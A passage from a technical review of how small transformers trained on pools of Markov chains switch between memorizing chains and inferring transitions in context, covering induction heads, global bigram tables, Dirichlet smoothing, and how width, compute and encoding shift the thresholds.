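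Wurgaft and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary and note that Carroll's omits the power-law slowdown of training. The learning coefficient also depends on the architecture, so Carroll's group could not compute it directly for the ideal predictors and made only a qualitative comparison. However, a complexity measure tied to the network itself may be closer to what affects training than the size of a compressed file.

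### Two estimates of a ceiling

Under both formulas, memorizing eventually wins whenever it has the lower loss. Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold, K2\*, above which it never wins. No single run can show this, because with a large pool the training loss keeps slowly falling and the network might still switch later. They therefore estimated K2\* from how the delay grows with pool size.

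The delay starts at the sharp drop in loss that marks bigram inference. It ends when the training loss first falls below that of ideal bigram inference, which no network can achieve without using stored chains. This marks the point where memory starts to pay, probably well before retrieval dominates the output. Using the median over four seeds, they fitted

$$\text{delay} \sim (K_2^* - K)^{-2},$$

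plus a linear offset, and obtained a threshold of about 7,000 chains. They estimated the exponent from the data too, as roughly 2.

The curve is hard to estimate from small pools because the diverging factor grows slowly there. By a hand calculation, the factor is 1.3 times its 128-chain value at 1,024 chains, 1.9 times at 2,048, 5.6 times at 4,096 and 47 times at 6,000. Any stronger growth at small pools has to come from the offset. A fit needs data from pools of several thousand chains to distinguish a ceiling from an ordinary power law.

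The second estimate counts memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues called a chain in the pool memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 nats lower than that of bigram inference. They chose this margin because the difference in loss fluctuated by about 0.001 nats in three networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains. The fraction of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they used the plateau of the fitted curve as its final value.

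The network memorized nearly the whole pool when it had up to about 256 chains. For larger pools, the plateau fell linearly, and extending that line gives zero at about 5,000 chains. This is close to the other estimate of 7,000, given how long the extrapolation is. But the two estimates are not independent, because they come from the same kind of network and the same loss comparison.

The line to zero also implies more than limited storage. If the network had room for a fixed number of chains, the memorized fraction would shrink in proportion to 1/K and never reach zero. If the fraction does reach zero, the network stores fewer chains from a pool of 4,900 than from a pool of 1,000.

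Weight decay might prevent retrieval from returning in large pools. Storing one chain improves predictions only on the 1/K of sequences that come from it, so in a pool of 7,000 it lowers the average loss by less than 0.00003 nats per prediction. Gibson and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.001, which pulls weights towards zero and could erase such a small gain. Singh et al.'s regularization results also suggest this, and repeating the count without weight decay would test it.

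### The task vector and the decoder

To find out what limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues used their small network, which has a task recognition head but cannot form an induction head. Its first MLP embeds pairs of states, and its second, the decoder, reads the averaged task vector. The memorizing circuit by itself reaches its limit at the pool size where the network's training loss is no longer lower than that of bigram inference.

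They varied one part at a time and searched for this pool size:

- A second hidden layer in the first MLP changed almost nothing, so embedding pairs of states is the easy part.
- For task vectors with fewer than 100 dimensions, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is plausible, because the number of well-separated points that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension.
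- Taking one of two hidden layers out of the decoder cut the limit by about a factor of ten, from somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chains to about 100.

They conclude that the main bottleneck is the decoder, which has to turn a task vector into the right row of the right matrix. The numbers don't carry over directly to the full transformer. Its second MLP block has a single hidden layer, for which the reduced model gives a limit of around 100 chains, far below 7,000. Other parts of the full network must therefore contribute to decoding, perhaps the first MLP block, which also feeds the second. Each search run also lasted at most 400,000 steps, so deeper decoders might have done better because they memorized faster, not because they had more capacity.

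The same circuit can also generalize, as the earlier comparison of behaviour and mechanism showed for very large pools and task vectors of about 100 dimensions. With a small pool, the model memorizes even if its task vector has room for the whole table. A large enough vector therefore makes generalization possible, but whether the model learns to generalize depends on the variety of the pool.

This makes the second threshold harder to interpret. A network wide enough for such a vector could move between memorizing and generalizing by changing only its decoder, without gaining or losing an induction head. The standard network, with a width of 64, is too narrow to hold all 100 frequencies separately, so it needs the induction head to generalize well.

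### A hard ceiling or a very long wait

The disagreement depends largely on which loss advantage goes into the formula. In the urn task, the ideal memorizing predictor's advantage shrinks quickly as the number of urns grows. I estimate by hand that, with 128 draws and eight kinds of ball, counting loses about 9 nats per sequence, while memorizing loses at most 2.8 with 16 urns and 6.2 with 512. The gap therefore roughly halves between 16 and 512 urns, and it nearly disappears with a few thousand. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the wait can become infinite when the two predictors agree.

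For ten-state Markov chains, the ideal gap changes little with pool size. In sequences of 256 states, it is at least 46 nats with 94 chains and at least 42 nats with 7,000. With these values, the formula gives a wait that grows as a power of the pool size, with no abrupt change at 7,000. A ceiling there must arise because a small network can store less than an ideal memorizer.

A pool of 7,000 chains has 630,000 free numbers, about seven for every weight in the network. Stored rows can be rough and still be useful, because they only have to be more accurate than the noisy estimates of bigram inference. This probably explains why the estimated ceiling is well above 1,000 chains, the approximate pool size at which there are as many free numbers as weights. If so, longer training sequences should lower the ceiling, because they make counting more accurate.

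The two accounts can fit together if ΔL is the advantage the network can actually achieve. If this advantage falls linearly to zero at $K_2^*$ and α is 0.5, the formula gives a delay proportional to $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, with the same exponent that Gibson and colleagues measured. The agreement depends on a convenient value of α, so it suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

| | Formula with ideal predictors | Formula with a storage limit | Gibson and colleagues' fit |
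|---|---|---|---|
| What lengthens the wait | a more complex memorizer | also a shrinking achievable advantage | closeness to the threshold |
| Pool of 10,000 ten-state chains | retrieval returns, very late | retrieval never returns if the advantage is gone | retrieval never returns |
| Evidence so far | urns, regression, classification | none | Markov chains, by extrapolation |

Some of the evidence for a ceiling could come from the way the networks were trained. The urn experiments showed that a constant learning rate can leave a network stuck between two predictors, and Gibson and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.001 with no schedule. This may partly explain their plateaus in the number of memorized chains. Repeating the training with a decaying learning rate could show whether the plateaus move.

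Raventós et al. concluded that above their threshold, longer training only brings a regression network closer to the generalizing solution. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this using the same kind of task. With pools of 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both the generalizing and the memorizing predictors during training, and approached the memorizing one faster. This undermines the earlier conclusion, but it does not show that the networks would eventually memorize, because the runs ended after 100,000 steps, while they still generalized.

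A finite network cannot retrieve accurately from an unlimited pool, so complete retrieval must fail above some pool size. For one architecture and one training recipe, 5,000 and 7,000 chains are reasonable first estimates of that limit. It is still unknown whether a network trained on a larger pool would stop memorizing altogether or keep storing a few chains very slowly. The most direct test would be to train on 10,000 chains or more with a falling learning rate and score each chain separately, because a few memorized chains would barely change the average loss.

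In a typical run of 100,000 steps, the distinction between a late return and no return makes little practical difference. Park et al.'s network with 2,048 chains was still using bigram inference at the end of its run, which is consistent with either. Its pool is below both estimates of the ceiling, so under all of these accounts, retrieval would have returned if training had continued.

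## Separating bigrams shared by all sequences from bigrams of one context

With a pool of one chain, every sequence follows the same transition matrix, so the network doesn't have to identify which chain is running. Both retrieval predictors use the current state's row of that matrix, and the limit on their excess loss, ln K, is zero. The network needs no attention, because each position already holds its own state. It doesn't need an MLP block either. The vectors between the embedding and the final linear map have 64 dimensions, which is enough for those two layers to reproduce any ten-by-ten table of log probabilities.

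Many transitions hold across almost all English text. For example, "the" often follows "of", so a model can store this pair in its weights as a global bigram. Other transitions hold only within one document, such as the surname that follows a character's first name. A language model needs both kinds, and several groups have studied how transformers learn them together.

### A task with both kinds of bigram

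Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, started from the 65 characters in a small collection of Shakespeare's text and measured how often each character follows each other one. These frequencies form the global table $\pi_b$. They then generated each training sequence in three steps:

1. Choose a few trigger characters. In some experiments the triggers are the same in every sequence (fixed triggers), and in others they change from sequence to sequence (random triggers).
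2. Draw an output character for each trigger, usually with equal probability for all 65.
3. Generate 256 characters. After an ordinary character, draw the next one from the global table. After a trigger, always write its output character.

The probability that character j follows character i in sequence n is therefore

$$p_n(j \mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger},\\ 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is a trigger and } j \text{ its output},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

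If "a" is a trigger with output "b", then "b" follows every "a" in that sequence. The network cannot infer the output at the first "a", but it can copy it at every later one. On these later occurrences, a two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

The two-layer networks used an induction head. With fixed triggers, the head was active only after those triggers, so the attention layer had memorized which characters they were. With random triggers, it was active after every repeated character, and the network had to predict either the copied character or one from the global table. Bietti and colleagues found that it often predicted the copied character when that character was unlikely under the global table.

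Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a character is a trigger in 5% of sequences and has appeared once so far, followed by j. A trigger would produce j with probability 1/65. If the global table gives j a probability of 0.001, the character is a trigger with probability 45%, and a second occurrence of the same pair raises this above 99%. If the global table gives j a probability of 0.2, the probability is only 0.4% after one occurrence and 2% after two, because a common pair is weak evidence of a trigger.

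### Weights as sums of outer products

Bietti and colleagues simplified the network to see where it stores each kind of knowledge. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values, used one attention head per layer, and replaced the MLP blocks with a single linear layer after the second attention block. Training then changes only four matrices, each of which can be interpreted as a memory that stores pairs.

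The memory rests on outer products. For a vector u of length one, the matrix $v u^\top$ turns u into v and turns any vector perpendicular to u into zero. A sum of such matrices,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top,$$

stores a strength $\alpha_{ij}$ for every pair of an input i and an output j. Multiplying W by $u_i$ and taking the dot product with $v_j$ returns roughly $\alpha_{ij}$, provided that the vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Random vectors in many dimensions are. In the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues mostly used, the dot product of two random vectors of length one is typically around 0.09.

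The global table fits this form directly. If $w_E(i)$ is the embedding of character i and $w_U(j)$ is the vector that the final linear map uses to score character j, the feed-forward layer can hold

$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top .$$

When the current character is i, this layer gives each possible next character j the score $\log \pi_b(j \mid i)$, and softmax turns these scores back into row i of the table.

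Gradient descent builds such sums by itself. For a linear layer that predicts the next character k from the current character z, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\Big].$$

Each training step therefore adds outer products of a current character and a next character. It strengthens the pairs that the network underestimates and weakens those it overestimates, until the predictions match the table.

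The other three matrices make up the induction head. The one in the first attention layer pairs each position with the position before it. In the second layer, one matrix pairs the current character with copies of itself stored as a predecessor, and the other pairs an attended character with the score for the same character. Bietti and colleagues checked each matrix by measuring how often it gave the highest score to the correct partner. They got similar results from a network with a nonlinear MLP, trained embeddings and normalization. With four heads per layer, the induction step spread over several heads, so matching each task to a single matrix depends on the simplified design.

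### The global table comes first

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together, the feed-forward layer nearly matched the global table early in training, while the induction head took longer to form. The current character's embedding gives the feed-forward layer a strong signal from the first step. The attention layers start by averaging the whole context, so at first they give it little more than noise.

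The parts of the induction head also form in a fixed order. Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the predictable output characters, and froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations. They found that the output matrix had to learn first. It can learn while attention is still uniform because the correct character always occurs somewhere in the context, while other characters may not. The second layer's matching learns next, since it then has something useful to select, and the first layer's attention to the preceding position learns last. Gibson and colleagues likewise found that matching in the second layer grows faster than attention to the preceding state. Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps, one per matrix in this order, are enough to form the induction head in an idealized setting with a single trigger and a uniform global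 table.

The diversity of the training data affected how quickly the induction head formed. It formed more slowly with fewer triggers, with rare fixed triggers, and with random triggers instead of fixed ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute the first two delays to the output matrix, which is trained on fewer output characters, and the third to the attention matrices, which must store more possible triggers.

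The distribution of output characters used in training also affected accuracy. Networks trained on uniformly drawn outputs did well on both uniform outputs and outputs drawn from the global table. Networks trained on outputs from the global table were less accurate on unfamiliar outputs, because the feed-forward layer already predicts many of the training outputs and little error remains to train the induction head.

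Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, turned this explanation into a formula. Their sequences contain pairs of tokens, and a two-layer network must complete the last pair. Common tokens have a usual partner across all sequences, which the network can memorize. A fraction $f_r$ of the tokens are rare ones that never recur in another sequence, and a common token appears with a different partner with probability $f_v$. Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the gradient that reaches the induction head shrinks by the factor

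$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v .$$

This factor is the share of the data that the memorized pairs fail to predict. If 10% of the tokens are rare and the common ones switch partners 10% of the time, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head learns from about a fifth of its original signal. If both fractions are zero, it gets almost no signal. Repeating the relevant pair b times in the context multiplies the gradient by b, as long as b is small compared with the number of pairs. The result assumes a large vocabulary and fully learned partners, so it describes the delay after memorization, not the first steps of training.

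### The best blend of table and counts

A trigger overrides the global table completely, but most transitions in real data probably vary less sharply between sequences. Suppose that each sequence has its own transition matrix T, and that row i of T comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $cP_{i1}, \dots, cP_{iC}$, where P is the global table. The mean of row i is then row i of P, and a larger c keeps the rows closer to that mean.

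The optimal prediction follows from the same Bayesian update as bigram inference, with $cP_{ij}$ in place of the one that the flat prior adds to each count. The posterior for row i is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $cP_{ij} + m_{ij}$, and its mean is

$$\hat p(j) = \frac{c\,P_{ij} + m_{ij}}{c + m_i},$$

where $m_i$ again counts the earlier visits to state i. The global table acts like c extra observations.

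Take c = 10, a global probability of 0.2, and five visits to the current state, four of which led to j. The prediction is (10 × 0.2 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 6/15 = 0.4. The context alone would give 0.8 and the table alone 0.2. Rewriting the formula shows how it divides the weight between them:

$$\hat p(j) = \lambda_i P_{ij} + (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{m_{ij}}{m_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{c}{c+m_i}.$$

In the example, the table has a weight of two thirds. If 80% of transitions still go to j, the weight shifts to the context as the number of visits grows.

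| Visits to the current state | Weight of the global table | Predicted probability of j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

The formula reduces to two familiar predictors in special cases. As c grows without limit, every sequence follows P, and the formula becomes the lookup for a pool of one chain. With ten states, c = 10 and a uniform table, $cP_{ij}$ equals one, and the formula becomes bigram inference with one added to each count.

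The formula comes from *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model* (MacKay and Peto, 1995). Engineers were already mixing noisy bigram frequencies with more reliable single-word frequencies, using weights tuned on held-out text. MacKay and Peto showed that a Dirichlet prior gives a similar mixture, in which the weight on the prior mean falls automatically as the preceding word becomes more frequent. Their model pulls every row towards the same distribution over words, whereas here each row has its own prior mean.

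They also warned against using raw frequencies as that common distribution. In a text that keeps repeating "you see", both words are equally frequent, but "see" is likely only after "you". A global bigram table has a similar problem. Suppose state A is followed by itself with probability 0.9 in half the sequences and 0.1 in the other half, while state B always stays with probability 0.5. The mean staying probability of A is 0.5, but the first kind of sequence visits A more than twice as often, so the frequency pooled over all the data is 0.66. A network that predicts from the current state alone would learn 0.66 and would have to correct it once it began to use the context.

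A transformer can compute the weight $\lambda_i$. In the construction from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, the induction head also attends to a marker at the beginning of the sequence. If the marker gets c times the attention of a matching position, its share of the attention is exactly $c/(c+m_i)$. The marker contributes a uniform distribution, which pulls the head's estimate towards uniform. To pull it towards P instead, a later block would have to combine this share with the current state's row of P.

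Adding a stored table to the head's output does not give the weighted average if both are log probabilities, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. With two states, a table row of (0.2, 0.8) and context frequencies of (0.8, 0.2) would always combine to (0.5, 0.5), however many visits the frequencies are based on. A nonlinear MLP block could compute the weighted average, but it is an open question whether training finds that solution. The chains in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* don't settle this, because even where rows share a common parent distribution, each sequence gets a new parent, so there is no table worth storing across sequences.

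### Feed-forward layers and attention

In the simplified network, the linear feed-forward layer was the natural place for the global table. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested this division of labour with a noisy version of the trigger task. A fixed trigger is followed half the time by the correct output, which differs between sequences, and half the time by a generic token, which is the same in all of them. The network can memorize the generic token but has to find the correct output in the context.

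A two-layer transformer first learned to predict the generic token and later formed an induction head. The trained network gave the generic token a probability of about one half, matching the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward block, the probability of the correct output rose to about 0.98. The generic token was therefore stored in that block, and the attention layer did not attend to positions where the generic token followed the trigger.

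They explain the order by the noise in the first gradient step. The feed-forward layer reads the current token directly, so the number of training sequences it needs hardly depends on the vocabulary size N. Attention starts by averaging many positions, which dilutes the signal, so it needs on the order of N sequences to learn the same association reliably. The proof covers one step of a simplified one-layer model.

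Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. They applied LASER, an earlier method that replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, to the feed-forward layers. After this change, a model with a billion parameters given the prompt "Madrid is located in" lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. This supports the idea that the removed part held generic word pairs. But "Spain" doesn't occur in the prompt, so that answer also came from the weights. The experiment therefore separates common word pairs from more specific knowledge more than it separates memory from context.

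The benefit was also uneven on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With one worked example in the prompt, LASER raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

Attention can also store a shared table. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used sequences that all share one transition matrix but differ in how much each of the last few positions influences the next state. The network has to store the matrix and infer each position's influence from the context. In their three-layer construction without feed-forward layers, the first attention layer holds the logarithms of the shared matrix and uses them to estimate which earlier position best explains each state. The second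 layer averages these estimates, and the third uses the averages to weight rows of the matrix. Networks trained from scratch learned a transition matrix close to the true one. Musat and colleagues' attention-only network likewise stored its usual partners in the output matrix.

The evidence from large language models is mixed. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reviews studies that place factual knowledge in feed-forward layers and attribute context copying to induction. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) also lists a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storing knowledge. Results on the synthetic tasks suggest that feed-forward layers, when present, learn simple associations faster, but they do not show that other layers cannot store them.

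### Recognizing or learning a task in language models

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction for pretrained language models given labelled examples in a prompt. In task recognition, the examples only help the model identify a task it already knows, while in task learning the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. Only task learning improved with larger models and more examples. The two roughly parallel retrieval, which needs only enough context to identify a chain, and inference, which keeps improving with more data.

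In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues tracked task recognition and task learning through pretraining in models with roughly 0.4 to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on 16 classification datasets with 16 examples per prompt. To measure recognition, they gave the examples random labels from the task's own label set, which reveal the task but not the mapping from inputs to labels. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples.

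An interval between two successive checkpoints counted as competition if one accuracy rose and the other fell, both by more than 0.01. Of 16 intervals, 6 met this criterion for Pythia-6.9B, 6 for OLMo-7B and 9 for MiniCPM-2B. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because two accuracies that fluctuate independently would move in opposite directions about half the time. The share for Pythia-6.9B also varied with the number of checkpoints, from 12.5% of intervals with 8 checkpoints to 53% with 32.

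Wang and colleagues also measured the intensity of competition, based on how much one ability lost for each gain in the other. The average intensity correlated at −0.59 with final accuracy on ordinary prompts. They tested at most eleven models, so chance could still explain this correlation. They called the relationship strong in the preprint's abstract but dropped that word in the conference version.

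In the Pythia family, larger models showed competition earlier in training but with lower average intensity. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models can devote separate resources to each ability. Models trained on more data showed competition later, which they attribute to the longer time needed to memorize the data. This resembles the slower memorization of larger pools of chains, but the models also differed in ways other than the amount of data.

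Finally, they took the checkpoint best at recognition and the one best at learning and averaged their predictions, with weights based on accuracy, because they had found earlier that the two abilities usually don't peak at the same time. Two checkpoints of Pythia-1B combined this way reached 56.3%, against 44.6% for the final Pythia-1B and 51.7% for Pythia-12B, and they conclude that the method combines the two abilities effectively. However, two randomly chosen checkpoints reached 52.7%, so about 70% of the gain over the final Pythia-1B came from combining predictions from the two kinds of prompt, whichever checkpoints made them.

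### From one shared table to a pool of chains

With a pool of many chains, as with a single bigram table shared by all sequences, whatever the weights already predict leaves less error for the induction head to learn from. The order of learning can differ, though. A single table is so easy to store that the model learns it before the head forms, whereas Gibson and colleagues found that a pool of more than about 94 chains takes longer to store than the head takes to form.

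In a large random pool, a global table is also nearly useless, because averaging the rows of many random chains brings them close to uniform. By a hand calculation, the average table for K chains improves on uniform guessing by about 0.4/K nats per prediction, which is 0.1 with four chains and 0.004 with 94. A global table is more useful for text, because documents on all subjects share much of the same grammar and vocabulary.

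With a global table, each further visit to a state shifts weight from the table to the counts. With a pool, a longer context instead makes the network rely more on the stored matrix, because the network can identify more reliably which stored chain generated the sequence.

A pool also needs more complex storage than a single table. A linear layer is enough for one table, but it maps the sum of two vectors to the sum of their outputs, as Bietti and colleagues point out, so it cannot give a new answer for a particular combination of inputs. A pool needs the nonlinear decoder in Gibson and colleagues' retrieval circuit. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a similar split in one-layer networks that memorize sequences. Early in training, a linear classifier could identify the sequence from the attention output with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy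 on the MLP's output stayed well below 50%. Attention seems to identify the sequence, and the MLP seems to convert that information into something else.

In the trigger task, a trigger's output changes with every sequence, so the global table can never predict it. The induction head is therefore always needed, and the two solutions can coexist permanently. With a finite pool, retrieval can predict every training sequence, so once it is accurate enough, the induction head is no longer needed to fit the training data. Yan and colleagues' deeper networks, trained on three major chains and a varying number of minor ones, fall between these cases. They kept both strategies, and both were useful on the training data when there were too many minor chains to store.

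## Changing which predictor wins

An experimenter who wants a particular predictor can start by choosing the pool size and when to stop training. Other choices, such as the network's width and how it receives the states, also move the borders between phases. Few of the experiments on these choices varied only one factor at a time.

### Network width

Park and colleagues found that widening their network from 64 to 256 raised the pool size needed for bigram inference 16-fold, from 64 chains to 1,024. Across the seven widths they tested, from 32 to 256, wider networks generally needed more chains.

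The factor of 16 is about how much the number of weights grows, because most weights sit in matrices whose two sides both grow with the width, and the wider network is four times as wide. By a hand calculation, the pool at the border holds about 6% as many free numbers as the network has weights, at both widths. This suggests that the border scales with how much the network can store, although pool sizes that double from run to run are too coarse to establish a precise law. A wider network also has a larger task vector, and in the reduced model of Gibson and colleagues, a larger task vector let retrieval handle more chains.

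Widening only the MLP blocks has a similar effect. When Park and colleagues made the hidden layer 16 times as wide as the residual stream instead of four times, a network trained on 64 chains never showed bigram inference. Changing the number of attention heads to 1 or 16 made no significant difference. They had expected more heads to support more strategies at once, and they speculate that a single head can support several by dividing up the residual stream.

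Wurgaft and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in their urn task, where a wider MLP led to memorization at larger pool sizes. In their formula, the exponent β on complexity fell exponentially as the MLP got wider, which they interpret as a weaker preference for simple solutions in larger networks. Because they refitted all three constants for each width, the lower β might partly reflect faster learning.

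### Equal steps or equal compute

An earlier study, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), linked larger networks to more generalization. It built thousands of classification tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by applying a random linear projection to the images and a permutation to the labels, both specific to each task. The transformer read a sequence of labelled images from one task and predicted the label of each new image.

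A plain MLP classifier, trained for comparison, saw one image at a time and could only memorize. The number of tasks it could fit grew linearly with its size. Transformers exceeded this linear limit. Above a certain size, and with at least 8,192 training tasks, they could fit a seemingly unlimited number and also learned new tasks from examples in the context. A transformer trained only on tasks made from MNIST reached 62% accuracy on pictures of clothing after 99 examples. With fewer training tasks, the transformers memorized them or, at intermediate numbers, used the context to identify which training task they were seeing, much as retrieval does.

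Kirsch and colleagues concluded that general in-context learning needs both many tasks and a large enough model. Park and colleagues at first found the same pattern with Markov chains, but it reversed when they gave every width equal compute instead of 10,000 steps. They estimated compute with the formula

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{states read in training} \times \text{number of weights},$$

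with a budget of $10^{16}$ operations for each network.

The reversal makes sense given the budgets. The figures for widths 32 and 256 are hand estimates based on the number of weights.

| Width | Weights, relative to width 64 | Steps at equal compute | Step 10,000 as a share of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 1/4 | about 430,000 | 2% |
| 64 | 1 | 107,978 | 9% |
| 256 | about 16 | about 6,800 | 147% |

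At step 10,000, the narrowest network has done a fiftieth of the training steps it gets under an equal compute budget, while the widest has already exceeded its number. A network that seems too small to generalize may not have trained long enough.

Park and colleagues argue that Kirsch et al.'s results have the same flaw. The argument is convincing for Markov chains, where they changed the training budget and saw the conclusion reverse. For the image tasks it remains an inference, because they did not retrain those networks. Kirsch et al. report an observation that supports this inference. In runs that all stopped at 50,000 steps, some networks were still on a loss plateau, and they note that these networks might have memorized or generalized with more training.

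Another of their results suggests a real minimum size. When they compared transformers with recurrent networks, performance depended much more on the size of the state, the memory a network can consult when it makes a prediction, than on the number of weights. A transformer's state grows with its width, number of layers and sequence length. Learning to classify images from examples probably needs far more memory than counting 100 kinds of transition, so a network too narrow for the first task could still manage the second.

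Neither comparison isolates the effect of width. At equal steps, all networks train on the same amount of data, but the wide ones learn more per step. At equal compute, the network of width 32 trains on about 60 times as many sequences as the one of width 256. The formula also doesn't track running time, and Park and colleagues' smallest networks took much longer to train. Even though their wide network stopped after fewer steps, which left retrieval less time to replace bigram inference, it needed a larger pool to show bigram inference at all. A narrow network trained for many steps is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a network that counts transitions.

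### Number of states

With two states instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared in Park et al.'s experiments, even with the largest pool of 2,048 chains. They explain that two-state chains are easy to store. A two-state transition matrix has only two free numbers, so the largest pool contains 4,096 free numbers, compared with 184,320 for ten-state chains.

However, the two bigram strategies hardly differ in this setting. A two-state chain is defined by its probabilities of staying in each state, so it can be represented as a point in a unit square. By a hand calculation, with 2,048 chains stored at random points in this square, a new chain lies on average about 0.011 from its nearest stored neighbour. Counting transitions in a context of 400 states gives each probability to within about 0.03. Retrieval therefore predicts nearly as well on an unseen chain as counting does, and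 the two are hard to tell apart by fitting a mixture of them.

Retrieval also has a smaller possible advantage with two states, because bigram inference loses only about 4.7 nats in total over a sequence of length 512, compared with roughly 74 with ten states. A network labelled as retrieving in this experiment may therefore still generalize well. A clear comparison of the two strategies requires enough states to keep the stored chains far apart.

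### Tokens and positions

In the standard setup, each state is one token, the unit the network reads. Park and colleagues also tried tokens that each represent both the previous state and the current one. With ten states, this takes 100 tokens for the transitions and 10 more for the first state of a sequence, which has no predecessor.

Under this encoding, single-token frequencies are bigram counts. The network no longer needs its first attention layer to fetch the preceding state, and averaging over the context is enough to identify the chain from its transitions. As Park and colleagues expected, the unigram retrieval phase disappeared, because bigram retrieval was now more accurate and easier to learn. The larger vocabulary also adds weights (about 6,400 in the embedding alone), but extra storage wouldn't explain why one particular phase disappeared.

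One of the standard tests fails with this encoding because shuffling the encoded tokens leaves the transition counts intact. A network that relies entirely on bigrams could therefore score near zero for bigram use. The experimenter has to shuffle the states before encoding them.

The position encoding affects how easily an attention layer finds the preceding state. With rotary encoding, a single rule for "one step back" works everywhere in the sequence, whereas with learned embeddings the network must learn to match each of 512 position vectors to the one before it. Park and colleagues found that learned embeddings significantly delay bigram inference and favour unigram retrieval, and they suspect that these embeddings make a precise induction head harder to form. This fits the idea of a race between circuits, since Gibson and colleagues also raised the first threshold when they slowed the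 induction head directly.

Bigram retrieval needs the preceding state too, which would explain why both bigram predictors came late in the run with 128 chains.

### Learning rate, batch size and an easy subtask

Lowering the learning rate during training moved some of Wurgaft et al.'s networks closer to full memorization. The idea came from random sampling methods, which reach the best solution more reliably when their randomness decreases slowly.

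Anyone who wants generalization therefore has a reason to keep the rate constant, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that a better match to their theory means faster memorization. But the effect depended on the warm-up and could disappear when they trained for longer. Park and colleagues saw no such effect on Markov chains, so the schedule is not a reliable way to choose the outcome.

In Kirsch et al.'s image tasks, networks could spend around 35,000 steps on a plateau before the loss dropped. Larger batches shortened the plateau, following a power law, and more tasks lengthened it. With too many tasks for the batch size, the network was still on the plateau at step 50,000. Gradients there were so small that the constant the optimizer uses to prevent division by zero kept it from scaling them up. Lowering that constant more than halved the plateau's length.

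Batch size made no significant difference in Park et al.'s experiments, possibly because their plateau lasted only a few hundred steps, so there was little to shorten.

Kirsch and colleagues also eliminated the plateau by using one fixed permutation of the labels, instead of a random one, in part of each batch. The network first memorized this easy subtask and then learned the general solution, even when the subtask made up most of the data. This seems to conflict with the Markov-chain results, where early memorization removes the error that the induction head learns from. The results may differ because the fixed permutation covered only part of the data, so the remaining sequences still provided a training signal. Kirsch and colleagues say that the transition needs further study.

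### Test chains from another distribution

Changing the test chains can change which network looks better, even though what each network has learned stays the same. Park and colleagues' context of repeating states 0, 1, 2 is an extreme case. A row drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution has an entry above 0.9 only about once in 100 million draws, so nothing like this chain occurs in training.

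The network's perfect score in the bigram inference phase came from a lenient test that checked only the most probable next state. After one observed transition from 0 to 1, bigram inference gives state 1 a probability of 2/11 and every other state 1/11, so it already makes the right choice. The probability of state 1 rises slowly, to 0.55 after ten identical transitions and 0.94 after 133.

Bigram inference also has a prior, and it predicts less well when that prior doesn't match the chains. Suppose the test rows come from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters at 0.1, which produces rows dominated by one or two states. After ten identical transitions, the best predictor for these rows gives the same successor a probability of 0.92, while bigram inference gives it 0.55. A network that doesn't depend on the pool can therefore still predict poorly on a different kind of chain in short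 contexts. The repeating-pattern test can't measure this, but a test with several Dirichlet parameters and KL divergence as the score would.

### Tasks that change during training

All the pools so far stay fixed during training. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) lets the task drift during training. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where stable environments favour fixed traits and changing ones favour traits that respond to reliable cues. The experiments use regression and image classification, not Markov chains.

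In the regression task, the network saw ten noisy points from a sine wave and predicted the value at another input. The wave's amplitude and phase changed from one training step to the next according to

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t,$$

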